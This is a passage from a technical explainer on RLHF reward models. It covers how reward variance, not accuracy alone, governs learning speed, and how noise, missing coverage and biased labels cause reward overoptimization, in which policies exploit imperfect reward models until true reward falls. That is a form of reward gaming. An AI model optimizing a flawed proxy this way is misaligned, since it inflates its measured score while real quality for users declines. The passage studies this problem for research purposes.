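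The second row requires a larger score than the first. If the reward model's scores were limited to between 0 and 1, then with β = 0.5, training could raise the odds of one response over another by at most a factor of exp(2), or about 7.4. A response that the reference model writes once in 10,000 attempts would still have a probability below 0.1% after training. An exact fit under the ordinary logistic loss does not impose such a limit.

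### Perfect accuracy and slow learning

Even a reward model that ranks every response correctly can be a poor choice for reinforcement learning. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) showed that the speed of learning depends on the reward variance, the variance of the scores over the policy's responses to a prompt. This variance equals half the average squared score gap between two such responses. If it is low, the policy's gradient is small and can't grow quickly during training.

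They prove that the time needed to raise the expected reward by a fixed amount is at least proportional to

(average reward variance)^(−1/3).

Suppose a policy writes three responses equally often. One reward model scores them 0, 0.5 and 1, and another scores them 0.50, 0.51 and 0.52. Both rank them the same way, but the second model's scores have 2,500 times less variance, and the lower bound on the time needed to train the policy is about 14 times higher with that model.

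A second theorem covers policies with a separate parameter for each response. It shows that training against a perfectly accurate reward model can take arbitrarily long to improve the true reward, while training against a model that ranks nearly every pair wrongly can improve it quickly. The second case is possible because the inaccurate model can score one very good response far above all the others, even though it ranks the rest in the wrong order.

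The researchers tested this with a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia policy and ArmoRM as the gold model. They trained five reward models on different mixtures of responses, which correctly ranked between 59% and 66% of pairs of the policy's own responses. They made a sixth by shrinking the gaps between the gold model's scores without changing their order. After they normalized all six to the same scale, the sixth had a reward variance of 0.11, compared with 0.31 to 0.63 for the others.

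Policies trained against the compressed model gained true reward much more slowly than those trained against the less accurate models. In the first couple of epochs, training against one of the trained reward models worked better than training against the gold model. With longer training, policies trained against imperfect reward models stopped improving sooner, and their true reward sometimes fell.

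Across the six models, the gain in true reward after one epoch had a correlation of 0.83 with reward variance, −0.40 with accuracy, and 0.94 with the average of the two. The sample is small, and one model was constructed to combine high accuracy with low variance, so the negative correlation with accuracy may not be typical.

Multiplying all the scores by a constant raises the variance but also amplifies the noise in gradient estimates. In preliminary experiments, Razin and colleagues found that rescaling didn't change the pattern. The relative spacing of the scores also matters, and when the fit is exact, the loss determines that spacing. In the earlier example of four ranked responses with scores between 0 and 1, if the responses are equally likely, the variance is 0.15 with the log utility and 0.25 with the log-sigmoid utility.

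Normalization can itself lower the variance within each prompt when the offsets between prompts are large. Suppose scores have a standard deviation of 1 within each prompt, and the offsets have a standard deviation of 3. Dividing by the overall standard deviation, 3.16, cuts the variance within each prompt from 1 to 0.1. Subtracting each prompt's average score before dividing avoids this.

Low reward variance isn't a problem for best-of-n, where a perfectly accurate reward model is always the best possible one.

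### Telling the causes of overoptimization apart

A policy can overoptimize an exactly fitted reward model for reasons other than the exact fit. The model may have memorized noise, but the comparisons may also have left out responses that the policy later produces, or the labels may have been biased.

Noise alone often makes optimization less effective without making true quality fall. Gao and colleagues analyse a proxy score that equals the gold score plus independent noise. If both follow normal distributions, the expected gain in gold score is the gain in proxy score times

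gold variance / (gold variance + noise variance).

When true quality and the reward model's error have equal variances, half the apparent gain is real, and true quality keeps rising with further optimization. Gao and colleagues therefore attribute the decline they observed mainly to responses unlike those in the training data. But this rule can fail when errors are rare but enormous. In the bandit, exactly fitting one comparison that a bad option had won gave that option an infinite score.

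Missing coverage can cause overoptimization even when the labels are perfectly clean and the fit is not exact. Razin and colleagues' five reward models are a direct test of this because they differed in how many training responses came from the policy. The model trained on none of the policy's responses correctly ranked 76% of UltraFeedback pairs but only 59% of pairs written by the policy. The model trained entirely on the policy's responses correctly ranked 63% of UltraFeedback pairs and 66% of the policy's pairs. Reward models that were accurate only on UltraFeedback responses were poor at training the policy and tended to lower its true reward.

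Collecting new comparisons as the policy changes should help with coverage. Gao and colleagues estimate that splitting the same total distance d into k rounds, with a new reward model in each, adds b · d · log k to the final gold score. They calculated this from their fitted curve rather than testing it experimentally, and they assumed that the constants stay the same in every round and that the distances add up.

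Biased labels are harder to detect, because a gold-model experiment treats the gold model's judgment as the truth. If annotators favour long answers regardless of quality, a reward model trained on more of their comparisons will learn that preference more accurately. Fitting the labels less closely may or may not weaken the preference. Gao and colleagues say the main limitation of their work is the mismatch between labels and what people actually want. Measuring that mismatch requires a separate source of judgments, such as experts who check the answers in detail.

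To isolate the effect of an exact fit, researchers could save one reward model at 80%, 95% and 100% training accuracy, then run best-of-n with each version on the same sampled responses. Best-of-n ignores the scale of the rewards, so a lower gold score at 100% would show that the last stage of fitting had made the ranking worse. If the drop appeared with noisy labels but not with clean ones, the cause would be memorized noise. If it appeared with both and disappeared after adding comparisons between the highest-scoring responses, the cause would be that the training data had too few of those comparisons.
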